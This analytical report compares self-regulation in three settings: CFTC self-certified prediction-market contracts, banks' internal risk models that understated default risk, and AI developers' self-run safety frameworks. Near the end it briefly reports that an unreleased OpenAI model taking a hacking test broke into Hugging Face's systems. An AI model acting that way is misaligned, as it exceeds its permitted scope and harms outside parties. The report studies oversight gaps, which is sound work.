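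Losses fell mainly on people who could anticipate them and respond. Traders choose whether to buy a contract, and clearing firms can refuse to handle it or demand larger deposits from customers, as many did with bitcoin. The exchange can suffer too. In 1976 the New York Mercantile Exchange lost its most important product and nearly closed after a major default on Maine potato futures. The protection is incomplete, since clearing firms still share losses through the guarantee fund, and a rigged wheat price can hurt farmers who never trade futures.

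Daily prices also helped, because traders notice within hours when a contract's price drifts away from the market it is supposed to follow, and they have money at stake in finding out why. When CFE's bitcoin futures first traded about $1,000 above bitcoin itself, anyone could see the gap. However, prices reveal clumsy design more reliably than skilled manipulation, because a manipulator's trades can look like ordinary buying.

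Familiarity was the weakest of these supports, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Beylin traced such changes through the CFTC's records, from contracts on grain to contracts on currencies, stock indexes and finally events. Most of the changes seemed reasonable on their own, but together they led to contracts with little use for hedging or for pricing anything. Exchanges listed only about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020, then 131 in 2021, according to the CFTC's *Event Contracts* (2024).

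## Self-certified prediction-market contracts, 2021 to 2026

Exchanges listed 131 event contracts in 2021, at the start of a boom. An event contract is a tradable contract that pays out according to whether a stated event happens, and an exchange that offers such contracts is called a prediction market. Exchanges could certify these contracts themselves and list them the next business day, just as they did with wheat futures. But an exchange that certified a contract on an election or a football game was also vouching for its own view of whether the product is finance or gambling, a legal question on which judges still disagree.

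### Hedging and betting with the same contract

A typical event contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 percent. The CFTC points out that traders set this price by trading with one another, whereas a gambling company typically sets its own odds.

Some buyers have a real risk to cover. Gouker (2026), in *I Got An Email From Kalshi Asking If I Wanted To Hedge*, reproduced a marketing email from Kalshi, the exchange at the center of most of the disputes. The email described Adam Farr, who runs a property business in the ski town of Big Sky and loses bookings when the resort opens late. He bought "No" on the resort opening before November 22. Suppose he bought 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each. A late opening would pay him $10,000, a profit of $8,000. If the resort opened on time, he would lose the $2,000 he spent,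 much like an insurance premium. Someone with no connection to Big Sky could buy the same contract for fun, and its terms do not distinguish between the two buyers.

The label matters because states regulate gambling and the federal government regulates futures. Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over futures in 1974. In 2010 it extended that jurisdiction to swaps, a broad class that includes contracts whose payments depend on an event with possible economic consequences. If event contracts are swaps and federal law overrides state law, one federal registration lets an exchange offer football contracts in all fifty states. If state gambling law applies, the exchange must comply with each state's law or stay out of that state.

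### The special rule

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC a way to stop some event contracts. Under a provision known as the special rule, the agency "may determine" that a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves one of these:

- activity that is unlawful under federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- similar activity that the CFTC identifies by regulation

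After such a finding, no exchange may list the contract. The CFTC now reads the rule as requiring it to establish that the contract depends on an event, involves a listed activity, and is contrary to the public interest. Involving a listed activity is therefore not enough to make a contract illegal.

The CFTC's 2011 regulation carrying out the special rule said that exchanges "shall not list" contracts involving the named activities, and did not mention a public interest finding. The agency left "gaming" undefined, though it agreed that a definition would help. It also created a 90-day review, during which it must ask the exchange to suspend the contract, although the statute does not oblige the exchange to comply.

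Congress said little about what it wanted. In a short exchange on the Senate floor in July 2010, the rule's author, Blanche Lincoln, said that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would serve no real commercial purpose and "would be used solely for gambling." In April 2026, no longer a senator, she wrote to the CFTC that the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because of its effects on advertising, clothing sales and hospitality. Her 2010 remarks are better evidence of what senators understood when they voted, but courts give floor speeches little weight, and the rule's text leaves the decision to the CFTC.

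### Film, football and election contracts before 2025

An exchange could settle a legal doubt before anyone traded by asking the CFTC to approve a contract. An exchange called Media Derivatives did this in March 2010 for contracts on a film's opening-weekend revenue. The agency approved them in June, relying partly on safeguards against insiders. Studios that traded had to set up internal firewalls, and their employees who compiled the revenue figures could not trade. Anyone with a large position who also controlled the film's marketing budget or release date had to report those decisions to the exchange. In July Congress banned contracts on box office revenue, and Media Derivatives' contracts never traded.

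Later exchanges certified their contracts instead. Nadex certified contracts on the 2012 presidential race and on control of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them in April 2012, finding that they involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest. It reasoned that the economic effects of an election are too unpredictable for the contracts to be used for hedging, and that the contracts could harm the integrity of elections.

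In December 2020 another exchange, ErisX, certified contracts on National Football League games. It limited the contracts to certain large traders with a commercial connection to the games, such as licensed sportsbooks that had taken too many bets on one side. The CFTC opened a 90-day review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before it ended. A commissioner later disclosed that staff had drafted an order to prohibit the contracts.

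Kalshi tried again to offer bets on elections in June 2023, certifying contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them that September for much the same reasons as in 2012, adding that many states outlaw bets on elections. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, canceled the order, ruling that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity. She did not consider whether they were contrary to the public interest. The CFTC appealed, then dropped the appeal in May 2025.

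Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "involve." The CFTC had considered the contract as a whole, so buying one counted as gambling on the outcome of a contest. On a narrower reading, only the event that decides the payout matters, and an election is neither a game nor a crime. But the CFTC's definition of gambling included staking money on any "contingent event," which describes every event contract. If they all involve gaming, Congress had no need to list war or terrorism separately. The narrower reading is less helpful to an exchange that wants to list football, however, because the payout would depend on a game.

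### Sports contracts and the growth in trading

Nadex, by then doing business as Crypto.com, certified sports contracts in December 2024, and Kalshi followed in January 2025. As of June 2026 the CFTC had used the special rule to prohibit contracts only twice, in 2012 and 2023, and both cases concerned elections. Sports contracts traded without any finding for or against them.

Trading across all CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). About $68 billion of that involved parlays, which pay only if several predictions are all correct. The two totals may not value contracts in the same way, since some counts use the $1 payout and others the price paid, but this is unlikely to explain why Kalshi's quarterly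 total was higher than the whole industry's total for 2025.

Sports accounted for about 70 percent of event-contract trading on the brokerage app Robinhood in the third quarter, down from 85 percent in the second. Robinhood's revenue from event contracts was $173 million, more than six times its level a year earlier.

Elections are now a small part of the market. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on the 2026 elections at $2.7 billion across Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Congressional races accounted for $1.9 billion of the 2026 total. That total was less than 2 percent of what Kalshi alone handled in that summer quarter.

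In *CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom*, Srinivasan (2026) attributed a sharp rise in self-certifications over two years to a shift in regulatory policy. In 2024 the CFTC proposed rules specifying which types of event contract were contrary to the public interest. In February 2026 it withdrew them and filed a brief supporting Crypto.com against the state of Nevada.

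### What a template filing hides

At the start of June 2026 the CFTC began to let exchanges cover multiple contracts in one consolidated filing. But by late July its Division of Market Oversight, which reviews filings, had told exchanges not to submit broad templates that combine many possible contracts in a single certification. Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) summarizes the advisory.

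A form with blanks can be harmless if each blank has only a few possible entries and the result is easy to check. Kalshi's 2023 filing, which covered whether a given party would control a given chamber of Congress for a given term, fits that description, since anyone can look up who controls the Senate. If an exchange instead certified the question "Will [person] do [action] by [date]?", the form could cover very different contracts. One might be about whether a central bank governor will resign, which an official announcement would settle. Another might be about whether a singer will mention a rival on stage. The exchange might have to rely on a fan's video to settle that one, and the singer could decide the result herself or tip off a friend.

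A reviewer who has only the template can't tell which source will settle a particular contract, what the exchange will do if two sources disagree, or who could control the outcome. According to the advisory, staff can't properly determine from such a filing whether the exchange has supplied all the information, explanation and analysis that Regulation 40.2 requires, or whether it has adequately evaluated the settlement method, data sources and legal compliance of each contract it intends to list.

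Exchanges may still certify closely related contracts as a class. Bulusu (2026), in *CFTC tightens event contract self-certification rules amid growing volumes*, reported that the advisory clarified when to file as a class and when to file individually. Class filings make sense for contracts settled in the same way from the same data, since a hundred of them need only one analysis. But the exchange makes the first judgment about whether its contracts are similar enough.

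The agency wants fewer filings because it can't keep up with them one by one. In June it said that reviewing similar submissions separately was impractical in some circumstances, and it hoped that one order covering a group of contracts would discourage others like them. Some subjects are also outside its expertise. When it prohibited Kalshi's contracts in 2023, one reason it gave was that it was not equipped to investigate election-related activities.

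### The public interest test proposed in June

On June 12 the CFTC proposed to replace "shall not list" with the statute's "may determine." Under the proposal, a contract would involve an activity only if an event in that activity decides the payout, which is close to the reading that favored Kalshi's election contracts. The proposal defined gaming as a rule-governed activity, done for recreation or entertainment, with measurable results that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Sports contracts would therefore fall under the special rule, and the CFTC could prohibit them if it found them contrary to the public interest.

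The proposal set out three general factors for that decision: how useful the contract's price is as information, what threats the contract poses to market integrity, and whether the exchange can administer it. Further factors applied to each listed activity. The CFTC treated contracts on games of random chance as likely to be contrary to the public interest, while its view of sports contracts depended on their features. It declined to revive the old economic purpose test, although it had used a form of it against both Nadex and Kalshi.

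Eight US senators had asked the CFTC to ban contracts on elections, war, terrorism and sports. The trading firm Susquehanna wanted case-by-case decisions instead. The CFTC sided with Susquehanna on this point, arguing that the word "may" in the statute gives it discretion that an automatic ban would remove.

Under the proposed timetable, a review works as follows:

| Days after the review opens | Step |
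|---|---|
| By day 15 | Staff send the exchange a statement of their concerns |
| By day 30 | The exchange can answer and offer changes to the contract |
| By day 60 | Staff can recommend a decision to the Commission |
| By day 70 | The exchange can respond to the recommendation |
| By day 90 | The Commission can prohibit the contract |

The CFTC would have ten days after a listing to open the review, and only the exchange could request or agree to an extension. If the CFTC did nothing by day 90, the contract could keep trading.

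This timetable is too slow for most sports contracts, though it could work for an election contract that an exchange lists a year ahead. A contract listed on Monday for Sunday's game would pay out before the ten days for opening a review had passed, so an order could stop only later contracts of the same kind. The proposal would let the agency review similar contracts as a group, which would help with the next season's games.

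The CFTC acknowledged that some contracts contrary to the public interest may trade while it reviews them. It called this an inevitable result of the statute, because it reads the special rule as allowing a decision only after an exchange has submitted a contract. It expected "some" exchanges to suspend trading when asked.

### Insiders and people who control the outcome

A trader usually needs a lot of money to rig a wheat price. With some event contracts, one person decides the outcome and can rig it, and anyone who learns the outcome early can profit without rigging anything. If a contract costs 10 cents and an insider knows it will pay $1, the insider makes 90 cents on each contract.

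The CFTC identified a different danger in its 2023 order against Kalshi. Someone who wanted to help a candidate could spread false information to influence how people saw the candidate's chances, and the market could give people a financial reason to do so. A trader could also manipulate the price itself to make a candidate look stronger. The agency predicted what traders might do without estimating how often they did it, so the order is evidence of a weakness in the product but provides little information about the amount of cheating.

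Players, coaches and referees are obvious insiders in sports. The safeguards for the 2010 film contracts dealt with a similar problem by identifying the people who knew or controlled the result and restricting what they could do. That required reviewing one narrow type of contract before trading, which would be hard to repeat for a template covering thousands of events. Ownership can also create conflicts. Gouker noted in an October newsletter that the football player Saquon Barkley had to divest from Polymarket.

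Federal law requires the exchange to watch for manipulation, so the company that certified a contract must also look for evidence that the certification was wrong, while it earns money from the trading. The CFTC can investigate on its own, but it would have to choose among a very large number of small contracts.

### The states go to court

Many states regard sports contracts as unlicensed gambling, and by December 2026 courts had issued conflicting rulings. Kalshi won the first major appeal in April, when the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sided with it against New Jersey (Grigera Naón 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). The court held that federal law gives the CFTC exclusive authority over event contracts.

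The states then won a series of rulings. On July 7, a federal judge refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi (PYMNTS, 2026, *Judge Rejects Kalshi Argument That CFTC Supersedes State Gambling Rules*). Later that month, the CFTC lost when it tried to protect Kalshi from Wisconsin's law (Dawson, 2026, *Federal Judge denies CFTC's bid to shield Kalshi from Wisconsin gambling law*). Kalshi lost again in Connecticut in August (Dawson, 2026, *Federal judge rejects Kalshi's bid to block Connecticut enforcement*). The most important loss came that same month, when an appeals court sided with Nevada and held that trading Kalshi's sports contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win in fight over who regulates*).

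New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict in September (ABC News, *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to take the case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). Former senator Christopher Dodd, whose name is on the 2010 act, and Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it put the act into effect, told the court in a brief that the act did not make the CFTC a betting regulator (Tupikova, *Dodd, Gensler and the AGA Tell the Supreme Court*, 2026). In December Kalshi asked the court to turn the case down for now, arguing that lower courts should first consider new CFTC rules (Tupikova, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*, 2026).

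New York is seeking $36 billion in damages from Kalshi and a temporary order to stop it from offering event contracts, according to Markets Media. Gouker also mentions criminal charges in Utah.

### Did certification open a market or decide a legal dispute?

Supporters of prediction markets can argue that self-certification let useful products start despite a hostile agency. Before the boom, CFTC staff had tolerated two small nonprofit markets for research and education, the University of Iowa's and PredictIt, with limits on how much each trader could risk. The agency then prohibited Kalshi's election contracts on grounds that a court rejected. If Kalshi had needed approval, it would have had to persuade the same commissioners before opening trading. Under self-certification, the CFTC had to justify a prohibition by a deadline.

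There is some evidence that the markets are useful. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Diercks, Katz and Wright that the CFTC cites, found that these prices may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. But the findings are about economic forecasts, and the CFTC reads the special rule as exempting contracts on inflation and other broad economic measures, so the paper lends little support to sports contracts such as football parlays. The CFTC prohibited Kalshi's election contracts in 2023 even though Kalshi had certified them, and a court later canceled the prohibition.

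Critics can argue that exchanges used certification to settle a contested legal question in their own favor by listing contracts first. This argument fits sports contracts better. In 2011 the CFTC told exchanges that they could get a definitive answer about a doubtful contract by applying for approval. Kalshi and Crypto.com could still have done so, but they certified their contracts instead, and millions of trades took place before any appeals court ruled.

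A product also becomes harder to remove once it is trading. In its June proposal, the CFTC justified the exchanges' new procedural rights partly by citing the "reliance interests" of people who trade the contracts. Those interests exist only because the exchanges had already listed the contracts. If the exchanges had applied for approval instead, the CFTC would have faced the same legal question before any customers had positions to lose.

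The exchanges may have certified their contracts honestly. The Third Circuit accepted their main argument, and a firm may rely on a reasonable reading of an unclear law. But each exchange had a large financial interest in the question it was judging, and no one could tell from an audit or a price whether it had judged correctly. Flip Pidot, an executive at PredictIt, told Fortune that the Supreme Court might decide the matter by the end of 2027. By then Kalshi would have been selling sports contracts for almost three years.

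## Banks that measured their own risk

Under rules that took effect in 2007, many large banks estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and those estimates determine how much of the shareholders' money must back each loan. The bank builds the model and a government supervisor approves it, with no SRO involved. Economists can then compare the estimates with how many borrowers default within a year. AI developers also evaluate their own models, but they have no comparable record of outcomes.

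### Why a lower estimate saves money

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders instead of depositors and other lenders. A bank that makes €100 of loans with €8 of capital can lose €8 before its depositors and other lenders lose money. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue leave part of any large loss to the public, so shareholders would often prefer to put up less capital, and regulators therefore set a minimum.

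The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking standards, published its first capital rules in 1988. They work like this:

required capital = loan × risk weight × 8%.

The risk weight for an ordinary corporate loan was 100 percent, however sound or shaky the company. A bank could lend to a weaker company at a higher interest rate without holding more capital, which encouraged it to take risks. The committee's second set of rules, Basel II, let banks calculate the risk weight from their own estimates. The most important estimate is the probability that the borrower will default within the next year, which a standard formula converts into a risk weight.

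Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, give figures for a typical German corporate loan. Applied to an unsecured loan of €10 million, they produce these requirements:

| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (fixed rule) | 100% | €800,000 |
| 0.54% | 76% | €609,000 |
| 0.38% | 65% | €519,000 |

Lowering the estimate of a borrower's annual probability of default from 0.54 to 0.38 percent reduces the capital the bank must hold against one loan by €90,000. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the two estimates differ by fewer than two defaults a year, so a supervisor would need data on a great many loans to tell which was right.

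### German banks' estimates and actual defaults

Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in Behn and colleagues' data, 45 applied to use their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one group at a time, because supervisors first had to approve the model for each group. They also reported default estimates for the groups still waiting, although those estimates did not yet affect their capital. Some companies had loans from two of these banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. This gave the researchers an unusually good comparison, because both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default in the next year.

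Banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower for the same company in the same year when the estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. Every year from 2008 to 2012, through both a recession and a recovery, loans under the new system defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. An unexpected recession can't explain the gap, because the same 45 banks' predictions for loans not yet moved to the new system were close in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards.

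The researchers sorted the loans under the new system into four equal groups by reported risk. The safest-looking loans had the largest errors.

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100, using reported risk | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
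| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76 percent more than the rules required. Most of the shortfall came from the safest-looking group.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew their risk estimates were too low. They charged an average of 8.8 percent on the loans to which they assigned lower risk, compared with 7.9 percent on the loans still waiting. The researchers had to infer these rates from companies' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. But the errors also matched the banks' incentives. Banks that were shorter of capital reported lower risk than other banks for the same company in the same year, and the gap was wider under the advanced version of the system, which let banks estimate more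 of the inputs themselves.

When a loan moved to the new system, its estimated risk did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have rewritten their old estimates. The error was concentrated in new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, the estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans made in the year before it. One possible explanation is that the models use some subjective inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, and bank staff had less reason to record a bad impression once doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. A supervisor who inspected the model would have found the formula it had already approved. This could all have happened without fraud, and Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

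According to a footnote, the gap was smaller for companies that also had a rating from an outside agency, which bears on how to prevent the problem. Borrowers usually pay for these ratings, so the agencies have a conflict of interest too, but a public rating gave supervisors something to compare with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1 percent of the companies had an agency rating, so the evidence is thin.

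### Different grades for the same borrower

American banks often share large loans, and each bank makes its own estimate of the borrower's risk. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) used confidential reports from 15 very large banks on 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter, so differences between the banks' borrowers could not affect the result.

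Some banks' estimates of the chance of default were consistently below the median, and these tended to be the banks with the least capital. Estimates from low-capital and high-capital banks could differ by as much as one percentage point, which could change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third. The pattern was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio.

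A cautious bank might hold more capital and also give harsher grades, even if no one was trying to save money. To test this, Plosser and Santos looked at changes within each bank over time, which removes lasting differences in how cautious banks are. The relationship between capital and grades remained. They also found that low-capital banks' risk estimates did less to explain the interest rates on loans those banks had arranged, whereas a bank that sincerely saw less risk should have charged lower rates.

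Two features weaken the study somewhat. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, so they may have been responding to rules they expected to face later. The study also found more underestimation for riskier borrowers, while Behn and colleagues found the most for the safest ones. Both papers explain their result by the shape of the same formula. A small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe loan, and a risky loan needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Because this reasoning fits either pattern, the link with low capital is better evidence of motive than the kind of borrower.

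Banks can also disagree honestly. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links differences between banks' risk estimates for the same loan to their models, their private information and their incentives. A low estimate from one bank is therefore a reason to ask questions, not proof that the bank deliberately understated the risk.

### Trading losses that exceeded the forecast

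Banks also estimate how much they could lose on the stocks, bonds and derivatives they trade. The usual measure, value at risk, is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 of these larger losses, called breaches, per quarter, whether the bank takes large risks or small ones.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The average was 0.54 breaches a quarter over the whole period, but 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. The models overstated risk in calm years and greatly understated it in the financial crisis.

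Banks also had more breaches after losing capital. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, a typical change in this sample, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, bringing the total to about three times the average. This link was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

The rules penalize a bank for frequent breaches. A bank must hold capital of three times its ten-day value at risk. The multiplier starts to rise at five breaches in a year and reaches four at ten or more. A simple calculation suggests that the higher multiplier is too weak a penalty by itself. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million, but it reports $70 million and holds $210 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about 13 breaches in a year of 250 trading days.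 Its multiplier then rises to four and it must hold $280 million, which is still less than the $300 million it should have held from the start. Any deterrence has to come from the closer scrutiny that follows, and a bank short of capital may accept that risk to get through a bad year.

As a further test, the researchers compared banks just above and just below the threshold of five breaches. A bank with four in the past year has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank that has just passed five has less reason because it already faces much of the extra scrutiny. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Turbulent markets can last for months, so some banks above the threshold may have had continuing bad luck, but the researchers' main result held when they controlled for earlier breaches.

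A bank can lower its reported risk without breaking any rule. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk depended systematically on choices that regulators leave to the bank, such as the simulation method and how many years of past prices to use. They also found that banks with little capital chose less conservative methods.

### The SEC's program for investment banks

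In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary version of this system, the Consolidated Supervised Entities program, and five investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC already regulated their brokerage units but had no power to supervise their parent companies. Barr (2025), in *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle*, traces that gap to a 1999 law that let investment banks compete with ordinary banks outside the supervisory framework. The firms wanted a group-wide supervisor at home because European law would otherwise have subjected them to one abroad.

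Each firm agreed to let the SEC examine the whole group, to report its capital and cash reserves, and to measure the parent's capital by the Basel method. In return, its brokerage unit could use internal models to calculate its required capital. The SEC could not force a firm to stay in the program. The New York Times reported in October 2008 that the agency had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which had combined assets of more than $4 trillion.

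Bear Stearns ran out of willing lenders in March 2008 and sold itself to JPMorgan Chase with support from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. On September 26, SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the agency's voluntary supervision program for the five investment banks, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work."

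Critics blamed the 2004 rule for letting the firms borrow more than 30 dollars for each dollar of their own. SEC officials answered that the old limits had applied only to the brokerage units, while other parts of the groups did most of the borrowing that mattered. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gave the officials some support. Of the four firms for which it had 1998 figures, three were more heavily indebted that year than at the end of 2006, so the firms evidently did not need the 2004 rule to borrow on that scale.

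Still, the banks increased their borrowing while the SEC was supervising them, and Barr notes that they relied heavily on short-term loans, which left them vulnerable to any losses. Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, found that Bear Stearns was meeting the program's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. Those requirements therefore did not measure the danger the firm was in. SEC staff had noticed its heavy concentration in mortgage securities and its high debt but had not made it reduce either. Together, these failures are a stronger criticism of the program than the one about the debt limit.

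### The case for internal models

The fixed rule that models replaced measured risk poorly and rewarded banks for lending to weaker companies. Banks know their borrowers better than supervisors do, and regulators hoped that using this knowledge would also push banks to manage their risks more carefully.

The German data support part of this argument. The approved models were slightly better than those still awaiting approval at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, but they underestimated the risk of nearly all borrowers. A bank can use such a model quite well to decide which of two companies should pay more interest, but the model understates how much capital the bank needs.

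The 45 banks were also reasonably accurate on the loans for which their estimates did not yet affect their capital. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. They favor simpler rules that give banks less discretion, although they did not weigh the harm from too little capital against the possible benefits of the reform, such as the extra lending. Banks that adopted the models lent about 9 percent more than the others. Most small banks couldn't afford to adopt them, so the largest banks gained at the small banks' expense.

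### Comparisons, stress tests and floors

One of several remedies regulators have tried is to compare banks' risk estimates for the same loans. Britain's Financial Services Authority did this in 2012 with a hypothetical set of loans, and US regulators expanded their reporting on shared loans in 2009 partly to do it with real borrowers. Comparing each bank with the median exposes one that is consistently lenient, but if all the banks are too optimistic, the median will be too. Plosser and Santos also warn that a bank that expects to be compared may report what it thinks the others will report, which would make the estimates more alike without making them more accurate.

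A supervisor can instead run its own model. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve describes a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. The bank supplies the data on its loans, but it can't improve its result by lowering its own default estimates. The biggest banks all passed the 2026 test, according to Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. In September the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 to invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Inviting comment may help outside experts find mistakes in the models, but it will also give banks a better chance to learn where the models underestimate losses.

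A floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic estimate. Under the Basel Committee's 2017 agreement, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of the amount under the fixed rules. The floor applies to the whole bank, but if it applied to the €10 million loan alone, the fixed rule's €800,000 would make the floor €580,000. A bank whose model gives €519,000 would have to hold €61,000 more. For the safest group of German loans, the floor would raise required capital from €1.90 per €100 to €5.80, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. But a bank whose loans really are that safe has to hold the extra capital too, which brings back some of the old incentive to choose riskier borrowers.

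### US rules in 2026

The United States already has a stricter floor. The largest banks calculate their capital requirement twice, once by the standard rules and once with their own models, and must meet the higher of the two, as Forvis Mazars explains. When the standard calculation is higher, a bank gains nothing by understating its risk.

Regulators now want to remove most of the models. Their first proposal, in 2023, met what Debevoise (2026) calls "significant backlash," and they issued a new version in March 2026. According to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), it would replace the two calculations with one and no longer let banks use internal models for credit risk or operational risk (the risk of losses from events such as fraud and system failures). Simpson Thacher (2026) reports that banks could still model their trading risk, but only if supervisors approve and the models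 prove robust for each trading desk. Treating trading differently makes some sense, because traders' gains and losses can reveal a bad model within weeks, whereas loan defaults take years to accumulate. Begley and colleagues' findings suggest that even quick feedback isn't enough if the penalty is weak.

Regulators can take the estimates away from banks without requiring more capital. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* finds that this proposal and other recent rules would together cut required core capital by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank. On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the agency expected to finalize the rules shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

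## AI developers' safety frameworks: who sets the test and who grades it

Under their safety frameworks, AI developers decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release, whereas a German bank needed a supervisor's approval before it could use its own risk model to set its capital requirements.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote the framework it uses to make this decision. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

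### Who decides under each framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI tracks an area only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

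Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers misuse, including large-scale manipulation of people, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only if an internal body accepts it.

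Early versions of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, matched each level of capability with safeguards that the company had to have in place. The current version, 3.4 (2026), relies more on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models.

At all three companies, the company writes the thresholds and its own staff run most of the tests. The other powers are divided as follows:

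| | Who decides that a model passes | Who approves changes to the framework | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting a trust that elects most of its members | Risk reports with some parts removed, and a system card for each major model |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders, overseen by a committee of the board | System cards, with a summary of an internal report on safeguards |
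| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | The company | Model cards and summaries of the framework tests |

A system card is a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. Outside testers contribute to some of these cards, but the frameworks give them no power to fail a model.

All three companies have also made some commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them. Google DeepMind has written that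 its use of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. One company's lapse could therefore give the others a reason to relax their rules.

### OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, states that the company could not rule out that another unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

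OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the two conditions for that threshold, either of which is sufficient. A model must be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

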